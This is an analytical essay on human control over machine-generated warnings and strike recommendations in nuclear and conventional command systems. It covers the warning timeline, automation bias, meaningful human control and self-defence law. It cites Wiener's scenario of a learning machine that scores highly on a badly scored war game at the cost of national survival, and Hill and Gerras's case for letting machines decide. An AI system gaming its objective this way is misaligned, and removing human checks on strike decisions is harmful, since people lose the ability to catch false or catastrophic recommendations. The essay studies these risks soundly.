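# Human oversight of machine recommendations for pre-emptive nuclear and military strikes

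## How a strike recommendation reaches the person who decides

Nuclear command and control is the people, sensors, computers and communications through which a state learns of an attack, decides how to respond and gets orders to its nuclear forces. American officials usually call it NC3, short for nuclear command, control and communications. In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space support that decision.

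Most governments with nuclear weapons say that a human will always decide whether to use them. But a leader cannot see an incoming missile, and relies on an assessment of what is happening, a set of possible responses and advice on which to choose. Computers have shaped much of this before any person reads it. People who study these systems disagree about how much control this leaves the leader. Some fear that a leader with a few minutes and no way to check the warning will approve whatever response is recommended. Others answer that a leader who dismisses a sound warning on a hunch may do just as much damage. People now disagree in the same way about conventional strikes, where software helps to pick targets.

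The American system is the best documented. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes Russia's as similarly vast and also built around a single decision-maker, China's as simpler and newer, and India's and Pakistan's as more centralised, with a collective body in charge. The designers of the American system had to meet two conflicting demands, usually called "always/never" (Cortino and Murphy, 2026, *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*). The forces must always be able to carry out a president's order, and no weapon may ever go off without one.

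### From the launch to the president

Infrared satellites would be the first to detect a missile attack. They pick up the heat of a rocket motor during the boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, when the motor burns. Ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain pick up the missile later, as it coasts through space.

US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters that runs the nuclear forces, divided missile warning into three steps in a 2011 internal instruction. The Nautilus Institute obtained the instruction under the Freedom of Information Act, and Hayes (2026) goes through it in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*. Detection means picking out a launch against a background of aurora, solar glare and interference. Discrimination means using features such as location and heading to work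 out whether the launch threatens anyone the United States cares about. Notification means getting the result to the command centres by data link or voice. STRATCOM conceded in the instruction that staff can adjust the rate of "anomalous" reports but that the potential for them "can never be eliminated". Newer procedures may have replaced this text, though Hayes thinks the basic design still holds.

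*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a timeline in minutes for a Russian missile attack on the United States. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, reconstructed the timeline himself, and it is not official.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the missile's exhaust and sends the data to the warning centres |
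| 4 | Warning crews must report their confidence that a missile threatens North America: none, medium or high |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and dial advisers into an emergency conference |
| 9–10 | The STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the threat and the options, and recommends one |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight; computers update the predicted impact areas |
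| 10–17 | The president hears updates, may consult others, and decides |
| 17–22 | The Pentagon checks the president's identity and sends the order; crews authenticate it and send launch signals |
| 22–27 | American silo-based missiles fire |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

On this timeline the recommendation reaches the president before the radars have confirmed anything. If the radars pick up the missiles at minute 10, the president has about seven minutes left to weigh both kinds of evidence, and if they pick them up at minute 15, about two. According to an account on the National Security Archive's site, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, worked with a similar figure of three to seven minutes for the whole decision to retaliate. Both figures assume intercontinental missiles. In *On the Precipice*, Hays (2026) (Peter L. Hays, a space-policy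 specialist, not the Peter Hayes above) puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for intercontinental attacks and at only minutes for some submarine-launched, hypersonic or regional missiles. According to Blair, stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast would probably reach their targets undetected.

The emergency conference involves less deliberation than its name suggests. Around ten senior advisers and commanders should join it. Blair reports that some fail to join in time, both in exercises and in real events, and that those who do only listen unless the president asks for their views. The main voice is the officer who commands the forces that would carry out the strike. Decades earlier, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, wanted to keep judging whether an attack is under way separate from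 responding to it, because both would happen at a moment of "incredible tension and pressure". By Blair's account, STRATCOM has since become more central to the judging as well.

Very few alerts reach a president. Hart and Goldwater described three levels of conference. Duty officers at the command posts hold a missile display conference whenever the sensors pick up something that needs explaining. If the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command, thinks a threat is possible, a threat assessment conference brings in people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and starts measures to protect the forces. A missile attack conference adds the president. Between January 1979 and June 1980, the duty officers held 3,850 display conferences, 147 of which concerned a possible threat to North America. There were four threat assessment conferences in the same period, none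 of them over a real attack. Up to October 1980, nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference. Hayes found no comparable public figures for today, when the sensors pick up far more.

The computers in this chain detect heat, compare it with stored signatures and predict where warheads will land, but they don't produce a recommendation to fire. Crews attach a level of confidence, and a four-star officer turns the result into advice for the president. The computers still influence the decision because their picture of events makes some responses look reasonable and others not, and by minute 9 the president has almost nothing to check that picture against.

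### Why two kinds of sensor must agree

Hart and Goldwater noted that phenomena in the atmosphere and on the ground can produce infrared readings like those of a missile launch, and that operators cannot just reduce the sensitivity, because they might then miss a real one. To guard against false readings, the United States uses a rule called dual phenomenology, which the Congressional Research Service defines as drawing on "two independent information sources using different physical principles". A satellite detects the heat of a burning motor, while a radar bounces radio waves off a solid object. Sunlight on cloud might cause a false reading from the satellite, but the radar would not detect a missile.

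The gain from using both satellites and radars comes from their independence. Suppose, for illustration, that glare causes a false satellite warning on one night in a thousand and clutter causes a false radar warning equally often. If the two faults are unrelated, both will occur on the same night once in a million nights. If a single cause can produce both, the joint error may be as common as one night in a thousand. Computers that handle the data from both sensors are one such cause. Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that an AI system set to combine all the warning data would almost certainly have taken the false alarm of November 1979 for a real attack, because a realistic training tape contains everything the sensors would register in a real attack. Recognising the mistake required someone who could look outside the sensor data.

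Two satellites that view the same exhaust plume from different angles do not satisfy the rule, because both measure heat and the same heat source can cause a false detection on both. In its instruction, STRATCOM also asks for this "stereo" coverage, which helps to locate a missile.

Even when satellite and radar agree, they still don't show what the missile carries. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* explains that an incoming rocket may have a conventional warhead, and that only the flash at the end of its track makes the attack unmistakably nuclear. A president who fires before that flash has good evidence that missiles are coming but is assuming that they are nuclear. That assumption is fairly safe when hundreds of missiles are in the air, but much weaker when there are only one or two.

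Warning crews apply different standards to different threats. For short-range missiles aimed at forces abroad, STRATCOM's instruction put speed ahead of certainty and accepted more false reports, since troops lose little by taking cover unnecessarily. It also required operators in peacetime to take two separate actions before releasing a report, to prevent accidental reports, but let site commanders drop the second action in a crisis. Hayes points out that the regional and strategic warning systems share satellites and ground stations. He worries that an error in the fast regional system could now spread quickly into the more cautious strategic one.

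### Four strikes and the evidence behind them

A machine, or a person relying on one, might recommend four quite different things.

A pre-emptive strike is an attack on an enemy that the attacker believes is about to attack. The enemy has not yet launched anything, so the case for striking rests on intelligence about what the enemy is preparing and why.

Launch on warning means firing after sensors indicate incoming missiles but before they land. The warning depends on detecting something physical. The pressure to fire comes from the fear that incoming warheads will destroy silo-based missiles and command posts. The decision is final because the United States cannot disable its intercontinental missiles after launch. In declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2019), insiders such as William Odom, then a White House adviser, criticised prompt launch for the risk of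 accident, but successive administrations kept the option.

A country that retaliates only after impact loses some of its forces and possibly its leaders, but it almost eliminates the danger of responding to an attack that never happened. A machine could still err about who fired or which targets remain. Hays distinguishes firing after the first detonations from riding out the entire attack, and notes that American planners keep all of these options open and deliberately leave adversaries unsure which one a president would choose.

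A conventional strike raises a different question, usually whether the software has correctly identified a building or vehicle. Officers far below a head of state make many such decisions, which can still affect the risk of nuclear war. Lin imagines an AI system authorized to attack satellites that guide conventional weapons. If those satellites also serve the enemy's nuclear forces, the enemy may take the attack as the start of a much larger one.

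The most important of these distinctions is between a launch and an intention to attack. A second sensor can confirm or refute a launch within minutes, but an analyst or a program can only predict an intention. STRATCOM's instruction defines "strategic warning" as notice that hostilities "may be imminent". Such notice would probably come from intelligence sources and might arrive minutes, days or longer before hostilities begin. Hays describes a hypothetical crisis over the Baltic in which Russia disperses its mobile missiles and raises its alert level, and satellites detect ambiguous heat consistent with preparations for a launch. Russia would take these steps whether it was planning to strike or afraid of being struck.

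More data will not necessarily help. Lin observes that people can recognise a learning system's bad outputs only if they can test them against some known truth. States often fire test missiles and space rockets, which provide many known launches to test against, but no government has ever decided to start a nuclear war between nuclear-armed states. After a pre-emptive strike, nobody could find out whether the prediction had been right, because the predicted attack would either never come or come as retaliation.

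### Left of launch

Military planners call stopping a missile before it flies "left of launch", because they draw its flight as a line running from left to right. It can be done through cyberattack, sabotage or a strike on the launcher. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* traces what may be the first public use of the term to a 2014 memo between the heads of the US Army and Navy. They wanted cheaper alternatives to interceptors, including "'left-of-launch' and other non-kinetic means of defense", a phrase that ruled out bombs. In 2019 the first Trump administration's missile defence review added attack operations, meaning strikes on missiles before launch, to interceptors and passive measures such as hardening and dispersal. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists called the result a kinetic version of left of launch, and in effect a first-strike capability.

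Such an operation against a nuclear-armed state is a form of pre-emption, and it rests on the same kind of prediction. Even its mildest form, quietly disabling a command network, may seem serious to the state being attacked. The Congressional Research Service reports that American defence officials have said an attack on US nuclear command systems would be highly escalatory, and there is little reason to expect Moscow or Beijing to see an attack on theirs as less so.

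The memo, the review and some contracts are documented. Rhombus Power, which sells prediction software, has a $200 million contract with the US Air Force for an AI platform for strategic decisions. A trade magazine reported in 2024 that the company also tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government. The New Republic infers that AI is moving into left-of-launch operations, which is plausible, but a contract for decision software does not show that a system recommends strikes on nuclear missiles.

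The magazine also reports that one Rhombus product made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000, or 78 per cent, proved accurate. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the predictions were about. A program that forecast "no nuclear attack tomorrow" every day would have been right every time so far, but it would give no warning of an attack.

### Who acts, and who relies on whom

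The standard terms for human control classify weapons by what a person must do before the weapon fires. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* takes its definition of a human in the loop from a 2012 Pentagon directive. The table adds terms for software that advises people and for the two opposite mistakes people make when using it.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
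| --- | --- | --- |
| Human in the loop | The system cannot act until a person approves the action | A missile crew launches only on the president's order |
| Human on the loop | The system acts unless a supervising person stops it | A ship's gun fires at incoming missiles by itself while an officer can switch it off |
| Human out of the loop | The system acts and nobody is placed to intervene | A sea mine explodes when a hull passes |
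| Decision-support system | Software assesses a situation or recommends an action and leaves the choice to a person | A program ranks possible targets for a commander |
| Automation bias | A person relies on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants | An officer accepts an attack warning on one screen while the raw sensor display is empty |
| Algorithm aversion | A person rejects a machine's output for their own judgment although the machine is the better guide | A forecaster sees a good model fail once and goes back to guessing |

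Warning crews can report an attack that is not happening or miss a real one. In an instruction to its regional warning units, STRATCOM called these errors a "false report" and a "mission failure", and operators had to guard against both. Automation bias makes a person more likely to pass on a machine's false alarm, while algorithm aversion makes them more likely to throw out a correct warning. Whether the operator should override the machine therefore depends on whether its warning is correct, which they usually cannot tell from the console.

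The loop terms describe who triggers the weapon, but not where the recommendation came from or whether the person could have checked it. A president who approves a strike at minute 17 is in the loop by definition, even if software did all the work up to minute 9.

### Where automation and AI stand in late 2026

Mishra and Reiner note in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that automation and earlier kinds of AI have been part of nuclear operations for decades. Hart and Goldwater wrote in 1980 that the task was impossible without computers. The newer development is machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Even experts often cannot say why such a program gave a particular answer.

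*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes current American warning systems as semi-automated, in which machines detect and track and human operators interpret. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to filter out false missile tracks based on an object's speed, shape and altitude. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and identify connections analysts might miss. Agahi treats both as work in progress, and neither is a documented part of the chain that leads to the president.

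AI use in intelligence and planning is further along, mostly outside the nuclear system. Scharre and Depp (2026) find that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, apart from some work such as cybersecurity for nuclear command systems. The department has concentrated on intelligence analysis, operational planning and office work, and has used AI to support operations in Iran. One fairly harmless nuclear use was still only planned in August 2026, when the Air Force was looking for an AI interface to its Minuteman III missiles' maintenance data, which TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI* describes as spread over 60 disconnected systems.

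Experts disagree about how far AI has already entered nuclear command. Saltini and colleagues think it "highly likely" that the integration of cutting-edge models has begun. Their evidence includes agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic work with American nuclear weapons laboratories. The companies say these agreements cover research and the study of nuclear risks, so the agreements are poor evidence about warning or launch systems. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, saw no evidence that any nuclear state even intended to put AI directly into these systems. That seems too strong. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told the Senate that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" and spoke of adopting it into the nuclear systems architecture.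 The United States has therefore made its intention public, but not its actual use of AI. The safest summary is still Lin's, that nobody outside government knows how any particular country uses AI for any particular purpose in nuclear command.

Shanahan is more worried about an indirect route, for which the evidence is better. An analyst uses AI on an ordinary intelligence question, the answer goes into a wider assessment, and the people weighing a nuclear decision never learn that AI contributed to the assessment. Something close to the first part of this happened in spring 2026. The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* says that, according to the Department of War, an AI-assisted report wrongly flagged a Chinese ship as carrying components for nuclear weapons, and US forces nearly boarded it. Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy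 group, said that by public accounts an analyst had used a chatbot to help write the report. Admiral Richard Correll, the current STRATCOM commander, raised a related concern in an August 2026 speech reported in Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*. He warned that AI may let adversaries speed up targeting and cyberattacks, which would leave less time to decide.

Software that recommends nuclear options to a president is still only a proposal, as far as the public record shows, but former officials discuss it seriously. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior arms control official on the National Security Council staff, suggests that AI might detect an attack sooner, giving a president more time. Vaddi adds that it could recommend options, for instance by dropping targets that other weapons have already destroyed. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear and AI policy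 at the State Department and the White House, would use AI "throughout" nuclear command and control, leaving the president only the initial decision to use the weapons.

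## The argument that the human is a formality, and the argument against overriding on a hunch

Under McGuire's proposal, the president would still decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but AI would already have influenced almost everything the president knew. Critics would call that decision a formality, while their opponents worry more about leaders who act on hunches. Numbering the premises of each argument makes it easier to see where it could fail.

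### The formality argument

1. A person who approves a strike controls it only if they could realistically have refused.
2. To refuse, they need time to think, information that does not come from the machine, the authority to say no, and a cost of saying no that they can bear.
3. When a machine recommends a strike in a crisis, the person lacks several of these at once.
4. The person's approval is therefore a formality, and the machine has in effect decided.

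The worries about time and information go back at least to *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned that people's criticism of a fast machine may come too late to matter, much as a driver may hit a wall before he can brake. He added that the power to stop a machine is no use to someone who doesn't know that they should, just as good muscles may not be enough for patients with ataxia to stand, because they cannot feel what position they are in. Wiener thought it quite possible that learning machines would one day help to decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. They would have to learn from war games, since enough real experience to train them would probably wipe out humanity first. A machine that learned from a badly scored game might then achieve a high score at the expense of the country's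 survival.

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, had a different objection. He distinguished deciding from choosing, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a summary of his 1976 book of that name. Deciding is calculation, which a programmer can in principle automate, while choosing takes judgment, which can draw on emotion as well as numbers. *What computers shouldn’t do*, a University of St Andrews lecture slide, lists battlefield planning among the tasks Weizenbaum wanted to keep away from computers, partly because large AI programs are "incomprehensible". More time or better information would ease Wiener's problem, but Weizenbaum would object to letting a program settle the matter even if the president had a week to think. The four premises above follow Wiener and don't depend on any claim that machines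 are unfit to judge.

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, apply the argument to decision-support systems. They say that haste, overload and pressure from superiors often prevent the person deciding from really checking the software's advice or dissenting from it, which leaves only a "procedural façade of control". Such systems can look safer than autonomous weapons, on which lawyers and ethicists had mostly concentrated, because a person still makes the choice.

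How many of the four conditions a person lacks depends on their role. The table's times for the president and the warning officer come from Blair's timeline.

| Condition | President facing a missile warning | Officer who reports the warning | Analyst who reviews a list of targets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | Two to seven minutes once radar data arrive | About three minutes | Whatever commanders allow |
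| Independent information | Radar, if it has picked up the missiles | Raw data and other sensors | The intelligence file on each target, if there is time to open it |
| Authority to refuse | Complete | Can report low confidence, but does not decide on a response | Can reject a target |
| Cost of refusing | If the attack is real, the loss of silo-based missiles and perhaps of the government | Blame for a missed attack | Blame for a missed target or for slow work |

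Nobody can lengthen a missile's flight, so the analyst's shortage of time is the only one a commander could fix. Amoroso and colleagues call it "induced" because it comes from superiors who want people to keep up with the software.

Others share Vaddi's hope that faster detection would give a president more time. A speaker in Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026) describes the same reasoning, but thinks more people expect AI to be bad for stability because algorithms make mistakes. Amoroso and colleagues object more specifically that even a very accurate detector will occasionally report missiles that aren't there. Because a false report could have terrible consequences, someone has to check every report, which may use up the time the software saved.

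Both the hope and the objection look overstated for missile warning. On Blair's timeline, crews have about three minutes to report after the satellite detects a launch, so faster assessment could save at most three minutes there. Faster software would not let the radars pick up the missiles before minute 10. But waiting for the radar is also a check that takes no extra time, and people can make it without understanding the software.

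The lack of independent information is a more serious problem before an attack starts, because there is nothing yet for radar to detect. Officials would have to judge the enemy's intentions from satellite images, intercepted messages and reports that software had already sorted. *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* (Deeks, Lubell and Murray, 2018) describes how errors could build up along such a chain. A small bias in one program's output skews the output of a second, which then goes into a third. A human makes the final decision using evidence and a list of options that the programs have influenced.

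An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief (2026) argues that there is little point in having a human reviewer unless the reviewer redoes the machine's work, in which case there was little point in using the machine. One of its examples, which doesn't involve AI, is Microsoft's use of engineers in China to maintain US government cloud systems. Microsoft hired less skilled people in the United States, called "digital escorts", to enter the engineers' changes, and the escorts often did not understand what they were entering.

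The dilemma is slightly oversimplified, because checking an answer is often much easier than producing it. A radar crew can confirm a launch without repeating the satellite's work. The Cipher Brief piece also accepts that reviewers catch some obvious errors that a person wouldn't make. But a reviewer in a hurry cannot confirm that the machine's reasoning was sound, and when the machine forecasts an enemy's intentions, there may be nothing else to check.

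The third premise is true of some people and false of others. A president facing a missile warning has full authority and may have a good independent check, but has very little time. A president deciding whether to strike first may have days, but almost no evidence that the software hasn't processed.

### What meaningful human control requires

Putting a human "in the loop" doesn't guarantee any of the four conditions. Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, objects in *The End of the Loop* (2026) that the phrase sets no minimum for what the human must contribute, and that its meaning depends on where one draws the loop. He gives the example of a driver using adaptive cruise control, who is in the loop if it includes steering and switching the system on, but is only supervising if it covers just speed and distance. He would have the Pentagon drop the phrase and use meaningful human control as its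 standard for AI in targeting.

The campaign group Article 36 used the term "meaningful human control" in 2013 to distinguish real control of autonomous weapons from perfunctory control. Amoroso and colleagues extend it to software that advises. In their version, people must be able to judge whether the machine's picture of events is true, form a considered view of its advice, foresee the likely effects of acting on it, and filter out what they don't accept. To make this possible, they want designers to slow the process down where the stakes are high, make clear who is responsible for what, and train users to be sceptical. Slowing down could work for lists of targets but is much less useful against an incoming missile.

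Deeks and colleagues call the concept "deceptively alluring but substantively vague and unhelpful". Definitions tend to include the human's role, the information available and how effective the control is, but each of these is open to interpretation. It is unclear, for example, how much information is enough. This criticism is fair to most versions of the concept.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined human control more exactly in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), using two conditions they called tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. One way to test this is to ask whether the outcome would change if the object on the screen were a research rocket instead of a warhead. Tracing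 requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action at the last moment. An automatic gun on a ship might meet both if a captain who understood its limits had switched it on and it reliably held fire whenever an airliner approached. A president who would approve any recommendation fails the tracking condition, despite being in the loop.

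The tracking condition also corrects a weakness in the formality argument. An analyst who approves every target may have examined them all and found them sound, so a high approval rate is poor evidence that the analyst is a formality unless some of the targets were bad. A better test would be to insert a few recommendations known to be wrong and see whether the analyst rejects them.

Forecasts of an enemy attack meet this condition poorly. In Hays's Baltic example, software that reacted to Russia dispersing its missiles would make the same recommendation whether Russia was planning to strike or feared being struck, even though only a planned strike would give any reason to attack.

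### Who takes the blame

An operator who refuses a machine's recommendation risks, among other things, being blamed. Amoroso and colleagues quote Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that someone who overrides an AI system "will be personally blamed if the override goes wrong". Someone who follows bad advice can blame the AI. On this account, an operator who cares about their career will go along with the machine even when they have doubts.

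The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human in a highly automated system can absorb the moral and legal blame when the system fails, even though they had little control over what it did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator.

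Elish's account and Bostrom and Yudkowsky's can both be true, because they concern different moments. While deciding, an operator expects that following the machine's recommendation will be easy to defend. After a disaster, the organisation and the manufacturer have reasons to blame the person who signed. If Elish is right, following the machine is therefore less safe for the operator than Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggest. But an operator who foresaw this would still have some reason to comply, since anyone whose override goes wrong will have acted alone and against advice.

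The crumple zone also helps explain why an organisation might keep a human who adds nothing. The Cipher Brief piece observes that the human satisfies the policy and gives investigators someone to name. It argues for placing more of the responsibility on the developers, testers, commanders and policymakers who decided what the system could do. After a nuclear launch there might be nobody left to hold an inquiry, so the assignment of blame matters less for punishment than for how people act beforehand. Officials who expect the president to take all the blame have less reason to worry about the quality of the software used to brief the president.

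### The argument against hunches

1. A warning system is worth consulting only if it is more accurate than the people who consult it.
2. If it is more accurate, then it will usually be right when a person disagrees with it and cannot say why.
3. Dismissing a real attack can kill as many people as responding to a false alarm.
4. Unexplained doubt should therefore rarely defeat a warning.

In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College, go further than this. They doubt the Pentagon's official view that people and AI together will do better than either alone, even assuming that humans have some real advantages in judgment. The title refers to an episode of *I Love Lucy* in which two women wrapping chocolates on a conveyor belt fall behind as it speeds up and start hiding chocolates in their clothes. Hill and Gerras expect officers to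 behave similarly in a fast, large-scale war. They may approve recommendations in bundles, accept them without scrutiny, or change the software's settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach them. Each of these relieves the pressure for a while but makes the system less predictable.

Hill and Gerras agree with Amoroso and colleagues that people who have to approve too much too fast have only an illusion of control, but they draw nearly the opposite conclusion. If the human adds delay and errors but no real judgment, the military may do better to let the machine decide, and Hill and Gerras think this is probably inevitable. They also suggest that a machine designed to be sensitive to human risk might make more compassionate choices than a person with an AI adviser. As evidence they cite research by Shane Schweitzer and others on hiring, in which people judged job applicants to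 be less capable of complex thoughts and emotions after learning that an algorithm had selected them. If target lists have the same effect, keeping a human in the loop might add less humanity than people assume.

This is a serious argument about wars with thousands of drones and sensors, but it doesn't apply well to a nuclear launch. A president would face one enormous decision rather than a continuous series of them, and a two-minute delay would not disrupt the coordination of a network of other machines.

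Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, defends human departures from procedure in a 2026 article in the journal *Survival*, which the Russian-language news outlet RTVI summarises. He draws on Bernard Brodie and Thomas Schelling, two founders of nuclear strategy, to argue that deterrence depends on time, communication and the ability to reconsider, and that people provide these partly because of apparent flaws such as doubt and fear. He credits officers who followed common sense instead of the rules, including the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov in 1983, with preventing nuclear war. Orlando would use AI to analyse data and make systems more reliable, but not to decide whether to launch.

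History supports overriding a warning on a hunch less than it seems to. No country has yet launched a nuclear attack on another nuclear power, so every warning of one has been false, and an officer who dismissed them all without looking would have been right every time. We can learn from the famous false alarms that doubt can prevent a disaster, but not how often a doubtful officer would dismiss a real attack.

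Orlando also thinks that rivals may automate their arsenals regardless of any agreement. He thinks this could strengthen deterrence, since an attacker would fear a response free of conscience or hesitation, though this point is hard to reconcile with the rest of his case. If he is right, a reputation for human hesitation must weaken deterrence a little. Defenders of human doubt should probably concede this and argue that the benefits of doubt outweigh the lost deterrence.

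The first problem with the argument against hunches is its claim that a system must be more accurate than its users to be worth consulting. People keep smoke alarms that go off mostly because of burnt toast, and they are right both to keep them and to check the kitchen before calling the fire brigade. Missile warning has worked in a similar way. None of the possible threats that Hart and Goldwater counted was real, but nobody thought this was a reason to switch off the sensors, which are useful because people check their warnings.

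A system's overall accuracy is also weak evidence that it is right in a disputed case. Amoroso and colleagues stress that test results describe how a system performs over many cases and cannot predict what it will do in a particular one. Suppose that a detector is right in 95 cases out of 100, and that an experienced officer objects in six of the 100. If the officer's objections are unrelated to the detector's errors, the detector will usually be right when they disagree. But if all five errors are among the six objections, the detector will be wrong in five of the six disputes, even though its overall accuracy is the same.

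There is some reason to expect people to doubt a machine when it is wrong. Researchers who try to fool image-recognition software have found that it can make mistakes that people easily avoid. Amoroso and colleagues think nobody can currently rule out such errors in nuclear warning. If one occurred, an officer might see at a glance that something on the screen was absurd. But much missile-warning data means nothing to the naked eye, and people could lose their advantage there.

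The claim that a missed attack also kills is stronger for some kinds of strike than for others. A crew that refuses to fire an interceptor at a real missile may die within seconds. A president who launches on a correct warning would not stop the incoming warheads. By refusing to launch, the president would lose the country forces and perhaps leaders, whereas launching on a false alarm would start a nuclear war. A pre-emptive strike, by contrast, might destroy some of the enemy's missiles on the ground and save the people they would have killed, so refusing it could lead directly to deaths if the forecast of an attack was right.

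Deeks and colleagues suggest that governments should estimate in advance the damage from waiting, the damage from striking unnecessarily, and the damage the enemy would do after a first strike. Health services routinely make such calculations, but Deeks and colleagues doubt that senior officials do the same before they go to war. They also allow that a well-designed algorithm might in theory be safer than an irrational leader with access to nuclear weapons, though they regard handing over the decision as science fiction. A leader's hunch may favour a strike. The freedom to depart from advice would let an angry president attack when the machine had found no threat, as well as letting a cautious officer refuse to fire, which is the case defenders of human judgment usually picture.

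### A hunch, or a reason nobody has stated yet

Petrov's decision shows how hard it can be to tell a hunch from a reason. In *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, Kania (2018) attributes it to "a guess and gut instinct", but a few paragraphs later she explains that Petrov understood that a real American attack would involve far more than a few missiles. A decision made on gut instinct would worry anyone who wants warnings taken seriously, but Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles is a fairly good argument.

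Perhaps both are accurate, because people can respond to evidence before they can describe it. The psychologist Gary Klein collected an example from a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on what seemed to be a kitchen fire. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out. Soon afterwards the floor collapsed, because the main fire was in the basement. At first he attributed his decision to a sixth sense. Klein's questioning revealed that the living room had been too hot and too quiet for a small kitchen fire, and that the water had too little effect.

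Klein and Daniel Kahneman had long disagreed about how far to trust experts, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting a hunch. The situation must contain regular patterns, and the person must have had enough practice, with feedback, to learn them. How confident the person feels is a poor guide to whether the hunch is right.

Warning crews partly meet these conditions, because they often see harmless launches and sensor faults and usually find out quickly what each one was. An experienced operator's feeling that a signal looks like a fault may well have a real basis. Nobody has had comparable practice at recognising the start of a nuclear war, or at telling a frightened enemy from one about to attack, so a president's feeling that the other side is or isn't bluffing is based on very little relevant experience.

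Requiring a reason only from the officer who overrides a machine would favour the machine without justification, because many machine-learning systems cannot explain their estimates. If a program's unexplained estimate deserves weight because the program has a good record, then so does the unexplained judgment of an officer with a good record. Neither, however, has a record of forecasting nuclear attacks.

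A better test is whether the doubt changes with new evidence. An operator with a real but unstated reason should feel less doubt if a second sensor confirms the launch, and more if it detects nothing. They can often say where they would look next, even if they can't say what is wrong. Someone who would doubt the warning whatever the radar showed is reporting a mood or a settled unwillingness to fire. That unwillingness may be morally admirable, but it is not evidence of whether missiles are coming.

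Overriding a warning can mean dismissing it, waiting for the radar, asking another station or reporting lower confidence. Vague unease is a poor reason to announce that no attack is happening, but it may be enough to justify looking for two more minutes, if there is time.

### Can a prediction show that an attack is imminent?

International law requires a state to have reasons before it uses force. The UN Charter prohibits force between states but preserves the right of self-defence against an armed attack. An attack has begun once missiles are in the air, and *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality* (Roscini, 2026) regards the right to respond to an attack under way as uncontroversial, even if it has not yet done any damage. But a state that launches on warning may be responding to missiles that do not exist. Lawyers disagree about whether such an honest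 mistake excuses the state. Amoroso and colleagues note that the debate has mostly concerned cyberattacks, although a mistake about nuclear missiles would be far worse.

A pre-emptive strike raises the harder question of whether an attack that hasn't started is imminent. Some lawyers think that the Charter never allows a state to strike first. Those who disagree usually start from an 1841 letter by Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, about a British attack on an American steamboat, the *Caroline*. He wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Marco Roscini interprets this strictly, to mean that the attack must be unavoidable and so close that there is no time to try anything but force. Other lawyers would let a state act in the last feasible window of opportunity, particularly against cyberattacks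 or weapons of mass destruction, even if the attack is further off.

Webster's test fits badly with meaningful human control. It allows a first strike only when there is no time to deliberate, which is also when a leader is least able to check a machine's recommendation.

Deeks and colleagues consider a program that gives its users only an estimate that an attack is 90 per cent likely. They think this would encourage leaders to act on a percentage without knowing where it came from, and would leave the government with little to tell the Security Council, its allies or its own public, who would not accept "We went to war because the computer told us to". The International Court of Justice has held that the necessity of self-defence is a strict and objective requirement that leaves a state no discretion. Roscini concludes that a 90 per cent figure alone would arguably not be enough, and that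 the system would at least have to indicate its grounds.

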